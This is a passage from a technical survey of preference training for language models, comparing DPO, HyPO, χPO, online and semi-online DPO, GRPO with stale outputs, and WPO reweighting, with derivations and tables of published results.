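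5. Move the parameters a small step in the direction that increases $\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \lambda\,\ell_{\mathrm{KL}}$.

The symbol sg stands for *stop-gradient*. The code computes the value in the brackets but treats it as a constant when it differentiates. This looks like a programming detail, but the penalty depends on it. Changing the parameters changes reverse KL in two ways, because it changes both the log-ratio of each output and how often the policy writes that output. The product rule gives

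$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The last term is zero for the same reason that the fresh outputs cancelled out in linear SPIN. Step 4 produces the first term. A developer who differentiated the sampled log-ratio without the stop-gradient trick would lose the first term and keep the last, which averages to zero. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) derives this result for current reinforcement-learning code, where this mistake is easy to make.

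To reduce noise, Song and colleagues sample two outputs per prompt and subtract each one's log-ratio from the other's. Suppose the leaky policy produces A and C, whose log-ratios are 0.4 and 11.5. The update then makes C less probable and A more probable, each with a weight of about 11. If both outputs are A, nothing changes. About 17% of prompts yield exactly one C, so the correction is fairly steady over a batch of 64.

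(*HyPO* is also the name of an unrelated method in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026), which changes how DPO uses its reference model.)

### Estimating drift from samples

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 examine how to measure reverse KL, since most reinforcement learning on language models uses it. Write $\ell$ for the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ of one fresh output. Three formulas are common, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) works out what each one gives on average:

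| Formula | Average value | Average derivative |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell$ | Reverse KL | Zero |
| $\ell^2/2$ | Not KL in general | Gradient of reverse KL |
| $\ell + e^{-\ell} - 1$ | Reverse KL | Gradient of forward KL |

A formula that measures drift correctly can therefore still be wrong for training against it. The derivative of $\ell^2/2$ is $\ell\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, the same as in HyPO's step 4. The last formula is popular because its estimates vary less from sample to sample, but *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that it biases the gradient whether developers put it in the loss or subtract it from the reward.

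In the three-output example, if a softmax over adjustable scores sets the probabilities, the true gradient lowers C's score at a rate of 0.98. The forward-KL gradient lowers it at 0.095, about a tenth as fast. The gap would widen if the reference model wrote C more rarely. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports that correct gradients matter most when the divergence is large, and the DPO policies in Song and colleagues' experiments had reached divergences of 45 to 69.

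The outputs also have to be fresh. None of the estimators in *A Comedy of Estimators* gives an unbiased gradient once the policy being trained differs from the one that generated the outputs. Reweighting old outputs by how much their probability has changed can remove the bias in principle, but for long outputs the weights vary so much that the estimate is very noisy. HyPO avoids this by drawing new outputs at every step.

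Each sample can also provide more information. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) computes the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions at each position of a sampled output. This lowers the variance of the estimate and keeps it unbiased. If A, B and C began with different tokens, this method would detect the leak towards C even when the sampled output was A. If C came after an unusual opening, the policy would have to write that opening first, so sampling is still necessary.

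### Results against DPO and PPO

Song and colleagues tested HyPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and short summaries, with two sizes of the open Pythia model. GPT-4 compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones on 600 posts. The figures are averages over three runs, with standard deviations for the win rates in parentheses:

| Model | Method | Win rate | Reward-model score | Reverse KL |
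|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% (2.5) | 0.16 | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% (2.4) | 0.37 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% (0.4) | 2.43 | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% (1.9) | 2.51 | 49.0 |

The reward model was used only for evaluation. Both methods trained on the same pairs with the same human labels, and HyPO added no judge, so new judgments can't explain the gain. The 6-point gain on the larger model is well outside the variation between runs, but the 4-point gain on the smaller one is less certain.

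However, the comparison doesn't show that the fresh outputs were necessary. Both methods used $\beta = 0.05$, but HyPO had an extra penalty, so it was more strongly regularized. Song and colleagues did not include the obvious control, a DPO run with a higher $\beta$ or fewer steps, tuned to reach the same reverse KL as HyPO. If that run had matched HyPO's win rate, the benefit would have come from staying closer to the reference model, however that was done.

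*REBEL* (2024) offers a rough substitute. It introduced a reinforcement-learning method of the same name, and Song and colleagues mostly followed its setup. The paper's 1.4B DPO policy had a reverse KL of 29.6, close to HyPO's 27.1, and won 42.7% of comparisons to HyPO's 46.4%, which favours fresh outputs. But its 2.8B DPO policy won 53.7%, more than HyPO at the same size, with a reverse KL of 64.3. The policies in the two papers started from different fine-tuned models, and such differences can evidently matter as much as the choice between DPO and HyPO.

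To compare DPO and HyPO on general chat, Song and colleagues trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo and corrects for length, the starting model won 26.0% of the time, DPO 28.4% and HyPO 30.7%. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations graded out of 10, the starting model scored 8.10, DPO 7.75 and HyPO 8.09. The average over five knowledge and reasoning benchmarks changed little, from 65.1 for the starting model to 65.3 for DPO and 65.5 for HyPO. In this experiment HyPO also penalized each fresh output for its length, which DPO did not. This penalty is a crude score, so the outputs were not entirely unscored, and it may account for some of the improvement.

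Song and colleagues also trained HyPO and DPO for five passes over the TL;DR pairs instead of one. HyPO's reverse KL on held-out posts stayed well below DPO's, which confirms that penalizing drift reduces it even under heavy overtraining. But they measured only KL, so the experiment doesn't show how good the summaries were by the end.

HyPO takes longer to train than DPO because it has to generate outputs. It took 4 to 5 hours on TL;DR, compared with 1 to 2 for DPO, and 18 hours on the chat task, compared with 3 for DPO. It uses less memory than PPO because it doesn't need a reward model or a value network.

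The main objection to treating regularization as the whole benefit of fresh outputs is that PPO still clearly outperforms HyPO. In *REBEL*, PPO won 51.7% of comparisons with the 1.4B model and 67.4% with the 2.8B model, against HyPO's 46.4% and 50.5%. A comparison within *REBEL* itself is more telling. At 1.4B, DPO and PPO had drifted about equally far from the reference model (29.6 and 29.3), yet PPO's win rate was still 9 points higher. That gap is hard to explain by less drift, though PPO also used a somewhat different and larger set of prompts. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their theory may not capture everything that online RLHF does, and suggest that a learned reward model may generalize better than DPO's implied one.

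### Regularization without fresh outputs

If much of HyPO's advantage comes from stronger regularization, a better loss on the fixed dataset might achieve the same thing at lower cost. One simple option is to add a supervised term. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) writes the combined loss for one pair as

$$-\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big) \;-\; \lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}$$

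The new term rewards the policy for keeping the preferred output probable. This is enough to stop the leak in the three-output example without any sampling, because lowering the log-probabilities of A and B by 0.1 now adds $0.1\lambda$ to the loss on every pair, whichever of the two won. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) derives the supervised term from the cautious goal of choosing the policy that does best when an adversary picks the least favorable reward model among those that fit the comparisons reasonably well.

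*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 100 comparisons where this fails. The reference model writes an acceptable summary 50% of the time, a poor one 49% of the time, and two unusual ones, U and V, 0.5% of the time each. The true rewards are 0.5 for the acceptable summary, 1 for U, and 0 for V and the poor one. The developer knows that either U or V is excellent and the other worthless, but not which is which. There is a 13% chance that neither appears in the data, in which case both possibilities fit the data equally well and the developer may end up with the wrong one.

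Suppose this happens with $\beta = 0.1$. The best policy under a KL penalty then writes the worthless V 60% of the time, and its true expected reward is 0.20, below the reference model's 0.26. The supervised term doesn't help, because the policy that favours U and the policy that favours V give identical probabilities to every output in the data. HyPO's fresh outputs wouldn't distinguish the two policies either, since both have the same reverse KL. Samples would show that the policy has started to write V, but only a judgment of V could show that this is a mistake. A higher $\beta$ would reduce the loss in this case, though Huang and colleagues construct a harder case in which no value of $\beta$ works well for DPO.

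Their remedy is a penalty that grows much faster than KL when the policy favours a rare output. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over the policy's outputs, while KL averages its logarithm. Their method, χPO, replaces $\log z$ in the DPO loss with $z + \log z$, where $z$ is the ratio for a given output, and limits extreme values. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.05$, the best policy under KL can multiply an output's probability by as much as $e^{20}$, or 485 million. With the new penalty, the maximum is roughly 21. In the example above, V's share falls from 60% to 3%, and the expected reward rises to 0.47.

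Huang and colleagues prove that χPO can compete with any single policy that the dataset covers well, however badly it covers the others. This requirement is weaker than local coverage, and Song and colleagues suspect that it isn't enough for RLHF with a reverse-KL penalty. In theory, then, a method that uses no fresh outputs has a better guarantee than one that does. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) also finds that KL is inferior to chi-squared in the worst case, but that the two penalties are close as long as the policy stays near the reference model.

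χPO's guarantee also depends on a boundedness assumption. The new loss still uses only outputs in the dataset, and in the three-output example it fits the policy (0.67, 0.33, 0) just as well as (0.60, 0.28, 0.12), which leaks 12% to C. The theorem excludes the second policy by assuming that no policy the developer can choose implies an extreme reward for any output, including outputs that are not in the data. HyPO checks for such outputs by sampling, while χPO has to assume that they don't occur.

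In experiments χPO helped most where DPO was badly regularized. Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on TL;DR, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting of one pass and $\beta = 0.05$, χPO and DPO tied. HyPO beat DPO by 4 to 6 points at that setting, so fresh outputs may provide a benefit that a stricter offline penalty doesn't. The evidence is weak because the models and judges differed and neither paper compared χPO with HyPO. χPO also kept its policies much closer to the reference model than DPO did at the same $\beta$, so the comparison between them has the same weakness as HyPO's comparison with DPO.

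### Fresh outputs and forgetting

Staying near the starting model also preserves abilities that the new training doesn't exercise. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al., 2025) compared reinforcement learning on fresh outputs with supervised fine-tuning. Both methods reached similar performance on the new task, but models trained with reinforcement learning lost less of their earlier abilities.

For example, suppose a model answers a question correctly by method A 60% of the time, correctly by method B 10% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. Rewarding correct answers can remove the errors while leaving A six times as common as B, at a reverse KL of only 0.36 from the original model. If all the demonstrations happen to use B, supervised fine-tuning will push the model towards B alone, at a reverse KL of 2.3. Both kinds of training make the model equally accurate, but fine-tuning on the demonstrations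 changes it much more.

In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task, closely predicted forgetting. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives an $R^2$ of 0.96, meaning that KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. In a small image-classification task, reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning fell on the same curve, so forgetting depended on how far the model had moved, whichever algorithm was used. Fresh outputs would then be a convenient way to keep the movement small, but not the only way.

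*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a looser relationship. Reinforcement learning again moved the models less and caused less forgetting, but the correlation between KL and forgetting across all its models, methods and datasets was 0.52 ($R^2$ of about 0.27). Some models with a larger KL forgot less. The paper also describes the KL in Shenfeld and colleagues' work as forward, with the original model first. HyPO penalizes reverse KL, and a low value of one doesn't guarantee a low value of the other.

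These results support HyPO only indirectly, because the models in both studies learned the new task from scored fresh outputs. HyPO's fresh outputs are unscored, so they can only keep the policy close to the reference model.

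## Outputs scored by a frozen reward model

Scores from a frozen reward model let fresh outputs do more than limit drift, because training can then favour the better ones.

### One training step

In both policy-gradient training and online DPO, the policy generates several outputs for a prompt and the reward model scores each one. The two methods differ in how they use the scores. Suppose four fresh summaries of a forum post score 2.0, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

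A policy-gradient method first works out whether each output did better or worse than expected. PPO trains a second network to predict the score, and compares the actual score with the prediction. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a later variant that became popular for training reasoning models, uses the average of the group instead. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, write this *advantage* as

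$$A(y^i) = r(x,y^i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r(x,y^j)$$

The average here is 1.0, so the four summaries have advantages of +1.0, +0.2, −0.4 and −0.8. (The original version of GRPO also divides by the spread of the scores.) Training then maximizes, summed over every token of every output,

$$\min\big\{\rho_t\,A(y^i),\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A(y^i)\big\}, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}$$

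where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the policy that wrote the outputs. On the first update the two versions are the same and $\rho_t$ is 1. If the developer reuses the batch, $\rho_t$ moves away from 1, and with $\epsilon = 0.2$ the algorithm has no reason to raise a good token's probability by more than 20%. A separate KL term keeps the policy near the reference model.

Online DPO turns the scores into a preference pair. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists the steps:

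1. Sample $K$ outputs for each prompt from the current policy.
2. Score them all with the reward model.
3. Label the highest-scoring output the winner and the lowest-scoring one the loser.
4. Apply the DPO loss to that pair.
5. Start again with new outputs.

In the example, online DPO treats the summary that scored 2.0 as preferred to the one that scored 0.2 and discards the two in the middle. If the best summary had scored 1.3 instead of 2.0, online DPO would have made the same update, but the summary's advantage under GRPO would have fallen from 1.0 to about 0.5. The reward model's confidence therefore doesn't affect the online DPO update, though a larger $K$ makes close calls rarer. If scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of two outputs are 1.1 standard deviations apart on average, compared with 2.8 for eight.

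Neither method learns anything when all the outputs for a prompt get the same score. Identical scores are rare with a reward model but common when a program marks answers right or wrong. About half of the mathematics prompts in Lanchantin and colleagues' batches dropped out for this reason.

The DPO and IPO losses can run on old pairs as easily as on fresh ones, whereas PPO has no natural offline version.

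### The comparison by Tang and colleagues

Tang and colleagues used this property in the first controlled study of online and offline preference training. They worked with four public datasets: OpenAI's summarization comparisons, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and side-by-side votes from Chat Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. The procedure was the same for each:

1. Train an 11-billion-parameter *gold* preference model on the human comparisons. From here on it stands in for people.
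2. Relabel the original pairs with the gold model.
3. For the offline arm, train a 770-million-parameter policy on the relabelled pairs with the IPO loss.
4. For the online arm, train a 770-million-parameter *proxy* preference model on the same relabelled pairs and freeze it. Then train the policy with the same IPO loss on pairs of fresh outputs that the proxy ranks.
5. At many points during training, measure the policy's reverse KL from the reference model and its win rate against a fixed opponent on 2,048 prompts, with the gold model as judge.

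The opponent was hard to beat because it had trained online against the gold model itself. Unlike an ordinary reward model, the proxy reads two outputs together and estimates which is better. Its estimates depended slightly on which output came first, and online training easily exploited this bias, so the researchers had the proxy compare every pair in both orders.

Plotting quality against KL controls for how far each policy has drifted, which the HyPO experiments did not do, so equally drifted policies can be compared directly whatever their settings. In both arms, the win rate rose and then fell as overoptimization set in. At a given KL, the online policies generally won more often, and their peak win rate was higher on all four datasets. The difference was large for summarization and helpfulness and smaller for the other two.

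Two features of the design favoured the offline arm. Its results combine runs with three learning rates, three values of $\beta$ and two training lengths, while the online arm used one group of settings. The offline policies also learned from labels produced by the gold model that later graded them, while the online policies learned from a smaller model's imitation of those labels. The online policies still did better. However, the comparison uses KL, which measures drift, so it leaves out the compute the online arm needed to train a proxy and generate about 128,000 pairs of outputs.

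### Shuffling the fresh outputs

An online run produces far more outputs than the original dataset contains, and they come from many versions of the policy. To test whether this variety explains the whole advantage of online training, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, with the proxy's labels, and trained a new policy on the saved pairs.

If the new policy starts from the same point and sees the pairs in their original order, it repeats the online run exactly, apart from rounding differences in the hardware. Losing just one or two batches was enough to make the learning curves diverge drastically. The researchers then shuffled the pairs and trained again, so that the two runs had identical outputs and labels and differed only in timing. A policy near the end of training might see a pair that the starting model wrote, and a policy near the start might see a pair written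 near the end of the online run.

Shuffling removed most of the gain. Even with several learning rates and values of $\beta$ to choose from, the policies trained on shuffled pairs did little better than ordinary offline training, except on Chat Arena, where they came close to the online result. A small amount of shuffling did little harm on any measure, and quality dropped only once the order was thoroughly mixed. So outputs have to come from a fairly recent version of the policy, though not necessarily the latest.

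This is unusually direct evidence that freshness itself can matter, because a shuffled dataset differs from the online run's data only in its order. Such a dataset has little practical value as a substitute for online training, since a developer must complete an online run to obtain it.

Two further experiments limit the conclusion. The first replaced IPO with a loss called Best-of-2, which is supervised fine-tuning on only the winner of each pair. Online training still beat ordinary offline training on most datasets, but the shuffled pairs now performed about as well as the online run, so with this loss having the right outputs was enough and their order hardly mattered.

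The second experiment used larger policies, with 3 and 11 billion parameters, and the same proxy. On two of the three datasets tested, the gap between online training and shuffled pairs shrank considerably as the policies grew. The gap between online training and the original dataset shrank more slowly. Timing may therefore matter less for large models than for the 770-million-parameter ones in the main experiment. However, the larger policies also trained with smaller batches and for fewer steps, so size wasn't the only change.

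### Better outputs and better classifiers

Tang and colleagues also tested whether offline training does badly because the original outputs are mediocre. They had their final online policies, which had high win rates, write two new outputs for every prompt. The gold model labelled these pairs, and new policies trained on them offline for up to 20,000 steps. These new policies were only slightly better than the starting model and remained far worse than the online policies that wrote the data.

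IPO's theory predicts that, with unlimited data, the best policy will improve on whichever policy generated the pairs. But the theory assumes that the pairs cover every possible output, and real datasets never do. Suppose the starting model generates each of two excellent summaries once in a million draws. Even if training doubles the odds of the better one relative to the other, the policy will still almost never generate either. It improves only if the change happens to carry over to the outputs it actually generates.

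Other mixtures gave similar results. The researchers paired outputs from the starting model with outputs from an online policy at step 800, and also paired outputs from online policies at steps 800 and 4,000. Pairs with at least one output from the starting model worked better. A large quality gap within a pair didn't help when both outputs came from policies far from the starting model. The original dataset was hard to beat, probably because the starting model had trained on both outputs of every original pair and so wrote similar text. For offline training, then, outputs close to what the model already wrote were more useful than outputs that were only high in quality.

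A third possible explanation is that offline policies are worse at classifying which output is better. A policy trained with IPO or DPO can also act as a classifier that picks whichever output has gained more probability relative to the reference model. The separate proxy models agreed with the gold model on 70% to 90% of their training pairs, while the offline policies peaked at about 70%. If more accurate classification led to better writing, developers could fix offline training by improving the classifier.

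Better classification doesn't seem to lead to better outputs. Among the offline policies, classification accuracy had little correlation with win rate. The online policies scored below 50% on the original pairs but still wrote better outputs. None of the policies could rank its own outputs reliably better than chance. Training also lowered the probability of the original winners in every run, most sharply in the offline runs. The offline policies had evidently learned to separate winners from losers largely by making both less probable, the losers more so, which shifted probability to outputs outside the dataset.

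The proxy's accuracy, measured by its agreement with the gold model, also fell over successive batches from an online run as the policy moved away from the pairs on which the proxy had trained. The proxy remained more accurate than either kind of policy throughout, but its declining accuracy is one cause of the eventual fall in quality.

The experiments used simulated people and models that were small even in 2024, and Tang and colleagues warn that state-of-the-art models might behave differently.

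### How often the outputs need refreshing

Lanchantin and colleagues tested larger and newer models and varied the freshness of the outputs directly. They kept two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one to generate outputs and one to be trained on them. After every $s$ updates, they loaded the trained copy's parameters into the generating copy. With $s = 1$, every output is fresh and training is fully online. In offline training, the generating copy never changes, so all the outputs come from the starting model. They call training with intermediate values of $s$ *semi-online*.

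They used two kinds of task. For mathematics, a program checked each final answer against a reference answer. For open-ended requests from real ChatGPT users, a frozen 8-billion-parameter reward model called Athene scored the outputs. GPT-4o then judged the finished models on two sets of test prompts, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard:

| Method | Updates between refreshes | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
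|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

All the DPO rows for a given task use the same judge during training, so the differences among them approximately isolate the effect of new outputs. On AlpacaEval, new outputs added 23 points, and refreshing them every 10 updates achieved 93% of that gain. On the mathematics tests, refreshing them every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them at every update, within the margin of error.

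The Arena-Hard results are less clear. With GPT-4o as the judge, refreshing every 10 updates lost most of the gain. With an older version of GPT-4 as the judge, the same model scored 59.4, compared with 60.1 for online DPO, so the apparent loss may reflect the judge's preferences. On the open-ended task, refreshing every 100 updates made training too unstable to use with the chosen settings. The 1,000 training prompts last only 32 updates, so the policy would have gone through all of them about three times between refreshes.

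The reference model complicates the comparison a little, since some DPO runs updated it together with the writing copy. On mathematics, when the reference model stayed fixed, online DPO's answers could suddenly become very short, and accuracy fell too. Updating the reference model prevented this. On open-ended requests, the answers grew longer instead because Athene tends to favour length, so the researchers chose the final model by its length-adjusted score.

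Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BPO*, asked a related question about a fixed labelling budget. Every method in their study used the same number of preference pairs. Offline training collected them all from the starting model, while the other methods collected them in two or more rounds from successive versions of the policy. A frozen reward model stood in for human labellers. The policy was Gemma 2B, and the win rates are against reference texts:

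| Method | TL;DR | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 72.0% | 82.2% | 77.5% |
| Online DPO, fixed reference model | 77.2% | 90.6% | 96.9% |
| BPO, outputs refreshed once | 80.2% | 89.1% | – |
| BPO, outputs refreshed at every update | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.7% |

The first two rows differ only in the freshness of the outputs, and fresher outputs added 5, 8 and 19 points. Whenever BPO collects new outputs, it also resets the reference model to the policy that generated them. From the second row to the last, this change added another 12 points on TL;DR and much less on the other tasks. Online DPO with a fixed but highly trained reference model still lost to BPO, so a better reference model alone doesn't explain the gain.

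A single refresh of the outputs, halfway through training, thus brought a gain of 7 or 8 points. That is encouraging for anyone who must collect labels in rounds, but the reference model was reset at the same time, and no run included a single refresh without the reset. The same reward model also labelled the pairs and graded the results, so any gain from learning its quirks would have counted as improvement.

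### Stale outputs in policy-gradient training

Policy-gradient methods have been less tolerant of old outputs. Researchers studied this problem heavily in 2026, mostly for practical reasons. Writing long outputs is slow, and a training system runs faster if it keeps updating the policy in the meantime. As *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) points out, outputs then go stale without anyone choosing to reuse them, because the policy changes while they are being written or waiting in a queue. GRPO makes the wait longer. It needs the whole group's average before it can use any member, according to *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), so one slow output delays the rest.

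*GAC* (2026) measured the harm from stale outputs on reasoning tasks. Ordinary GRPO was clearly less accurate with outputs 16 updates old than with fresh ones, and it collapsed when they were 32 updates old. By contrast, semi-online DPO worked well on mathematics when outputs were refreshed every 100 updates.

The difference probably lies in the losses. The DPO loss compares two given outputs and is valid whoever wrote them. A policy gradient, like the gradient of HyPO's drift penalty, is biased on old outputs unless training reweights them by how much their probability has changed. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that with stale outputs a few very large *importance weights*, as these corrections are called, dominate each update. They track this with the effective sample size, which is usually defined as

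$$\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

One hundred outputs with equal weights have an effective sample size of 100. If one output has a weight of 100 and the others have a weight of 1, the effective sample size falls to about 4, and the update is nearly as noisy as one based on four outputs. One remedy is to take smaller steps when this number drops and to use a better baseline for the scores. This combination kept training stable with outputs up to 128 updates old.

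Other corrections also work. GAC, which controls how the gradients align during training, averaged 53.7% on seven reasoning benchmarks with outputs 16 updates old, compared with 53.8% for GRPO with fresh outputs. *COPC* (2026) identifies another source of error in PPO. Even when a token is weighted correctly, its advantage depends on how the old policy continued the text, and the current policy might have continued it differently. Correcting both the token weights and the advantages preserved the method's gains with outputs 64 updates old, and training ran 1.7 times as fast as ordinary PPO. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple method designed for old outputs equals or beats GRPO on competition mathematics and programming, with fewer samples.

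The size of the updates matters as well as their number. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) models collapse as occurring when the learning rate, summed over all updates, reaches a limit. Under certain conditions, this limit is about the same for runs with different amounts of staleness. A limit such as "32 updates" is therefore specific to one learning rate and one setup.

Most of these experiments used tasks with checkable answers, where the score stays accurate however much the policy changes. They measure how much staleness the training algorithm can tolerate. A reward model trained on human preferences has a separate problem: it becomes less accurate as the policy changes, and fresher outputs don't solve that.

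### Giving old pairs new weights

Importance weights suggest a cheaper option for preference training: keep the old pairs, but count the ones that the current policy might have written more heavily. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, justify this with a thought experiment. Let the policy write endless pairs of outputs and keep only those that happen to be in the dataset, where they already have a label. Each pair would turn up in proportion to the product of its two probabilities. The same result follows, without any sampling, from multiplying the DPO loss on each pair by

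$$w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l), \qquad w(x,y) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The policy's raw probability for an output would be useless as a weight. Fifty tokens with a probability of one half each have a joint probability of about $10^{-15}$, while the formula averages over tokens and gives 0.5. The final version also adjusts for prompts on which the policy is unsure of every token, since otherwise even its own outputs would get low weights there.

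On AlpacaEval 2.0, WPO's weights raised DPO's win rate from 20.6% to 24.4% for Mistral 7B and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over five runs. This required no new outputs or labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that the weights aren't a proper correction, because WPO doesn't divide the current policy's probability of an output by the probability under the model that wrote it. In that paper's own experiments, WPO still consistently improved on DPO.

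Zhou and colleagues also weighted one side of each pair at a time. Weights based only on the loser worked almost as well as the full method, while those based only on the winner did worse than the full method every time and usually worse than plain DPO. So it seems most useful to lower the probability of bad outputs that the policy is currently likely to write. This fits the finding that the order of the pairs hardly mattered with the Best-of-2 loss, which ignores losers.

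Reweighting can't add outputs to the dataset. If a policy starts to write padded summaries and no pair contains one, no choice of weights will discourage them. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't fully close the gap to fresh outputs. Their best results came from mixing five outputs from the starting model with one from GPT-4 Turbo for each prompt.

### Models that fresh outputs make worse

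In the same study, fresh outputs alone helped Llama-3-8B-Instruct but were slightly worse than old ones for Mistral 7B. The researchers attribute the Mistral result to the poor quality of its outputs, because training on a pair of poor outputs teaches the policy to imitate the less poor one.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, examined this systematically with five models. Their old pairs came from UltraFeedback, a collection of about 61,000 prompts with answers from various other models. For fresh pairs, the policy wrote two outputs per prompt at the start of a round. A small preference model called PairRM labelled both kinds, so the judge was the same. Each model trained with DPO for two rounds, in every combination of old and fresh pairs. The numbers are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 as the judge:

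| Model | Start | Old | Fresh | Old, then old | Old, then fresh | Fresh, then old | Fresh, then fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 27.8 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 44.5 |
| Zephyr 7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 19.2 |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

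After one round, the effect of fresh outputs is +6.3 points for Llama-3 and −7.1 for Zephyr. It is also negative for the three weakest models, but by less than 3 points. The effect can change sign during training. Fresh pairs were worse than old pairs in Zephyr's first round, but after a round on old pairs, fresh pairs added 12.5 points, while more old pairs added 3.0.

Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. In the first, *preference injection*, a model has learned too little about the judge's preferences to sample good outputs itself, so it needs diverse examples from elsewhere. In the second, *preference fine-tuning*, it can already write good outputs and gains more from high-quality examples. Llama-3, which Meta had already trained on human preferences, was in the second stage from the start. Zephyr entered it after one round of training on old pairs, and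 the three weakest models never reached it.

To separate these properties from freshness, the researchers also trained Zephyr on pairs that Llama-3 had written. These were better than UltraFeedback's but less diverse, and they weren't fresh for Zephyr. In the first round they did no better than Zephyr's own outputs (13.5 against 13.7). In the second they reached 29.3, compared with 23.8 for old pairs and 33.3 for fresh ones. Llama-3's pairs therefore produced more than half of the advantage that fresh pairs had over old ones in that round, and the remaining 4 points or so may be due to freshness. "Diversity" here means the difference in log-probability between the two outputs of a pair, so it measures contrast within pairs more than variety across the dataset.

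The study offers a simple test for choosing between the two sources. For each prompt, PairRM compares two outputs from the policy with two from the dataset. If the policy's outputs win more than half of the comparisons, the test selects fresh pairs, and otherwise old ones. (The paper's formula for the score swaps the two counts, but its algorithm and results match this description.) Llama-3 started with a score of 0.62, Zephyr with 0.40 and Phi-2 with 0.23. Zephyr rose to 0.66 after its round on old pairs. Running the test on 2,000 prompts takes about 3% as much compute as one round of training.

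The test picked the better source in 14 of 15 cases. Several of the correct predictions are less impressive because they concern differences of less than one point among weak models. The test failed for Zephyr after a round on fresh pairs, when it picked fresh pairs again but old pairs turned out better by 3 points. The overall pattern held for a second loss, SLiC-HF, with one serious exception. Llama-3 reached 28.9 after a round on old pairs but fell to 12.7 after a further round on fresh pairs, a collapse that did not occur with DPO.

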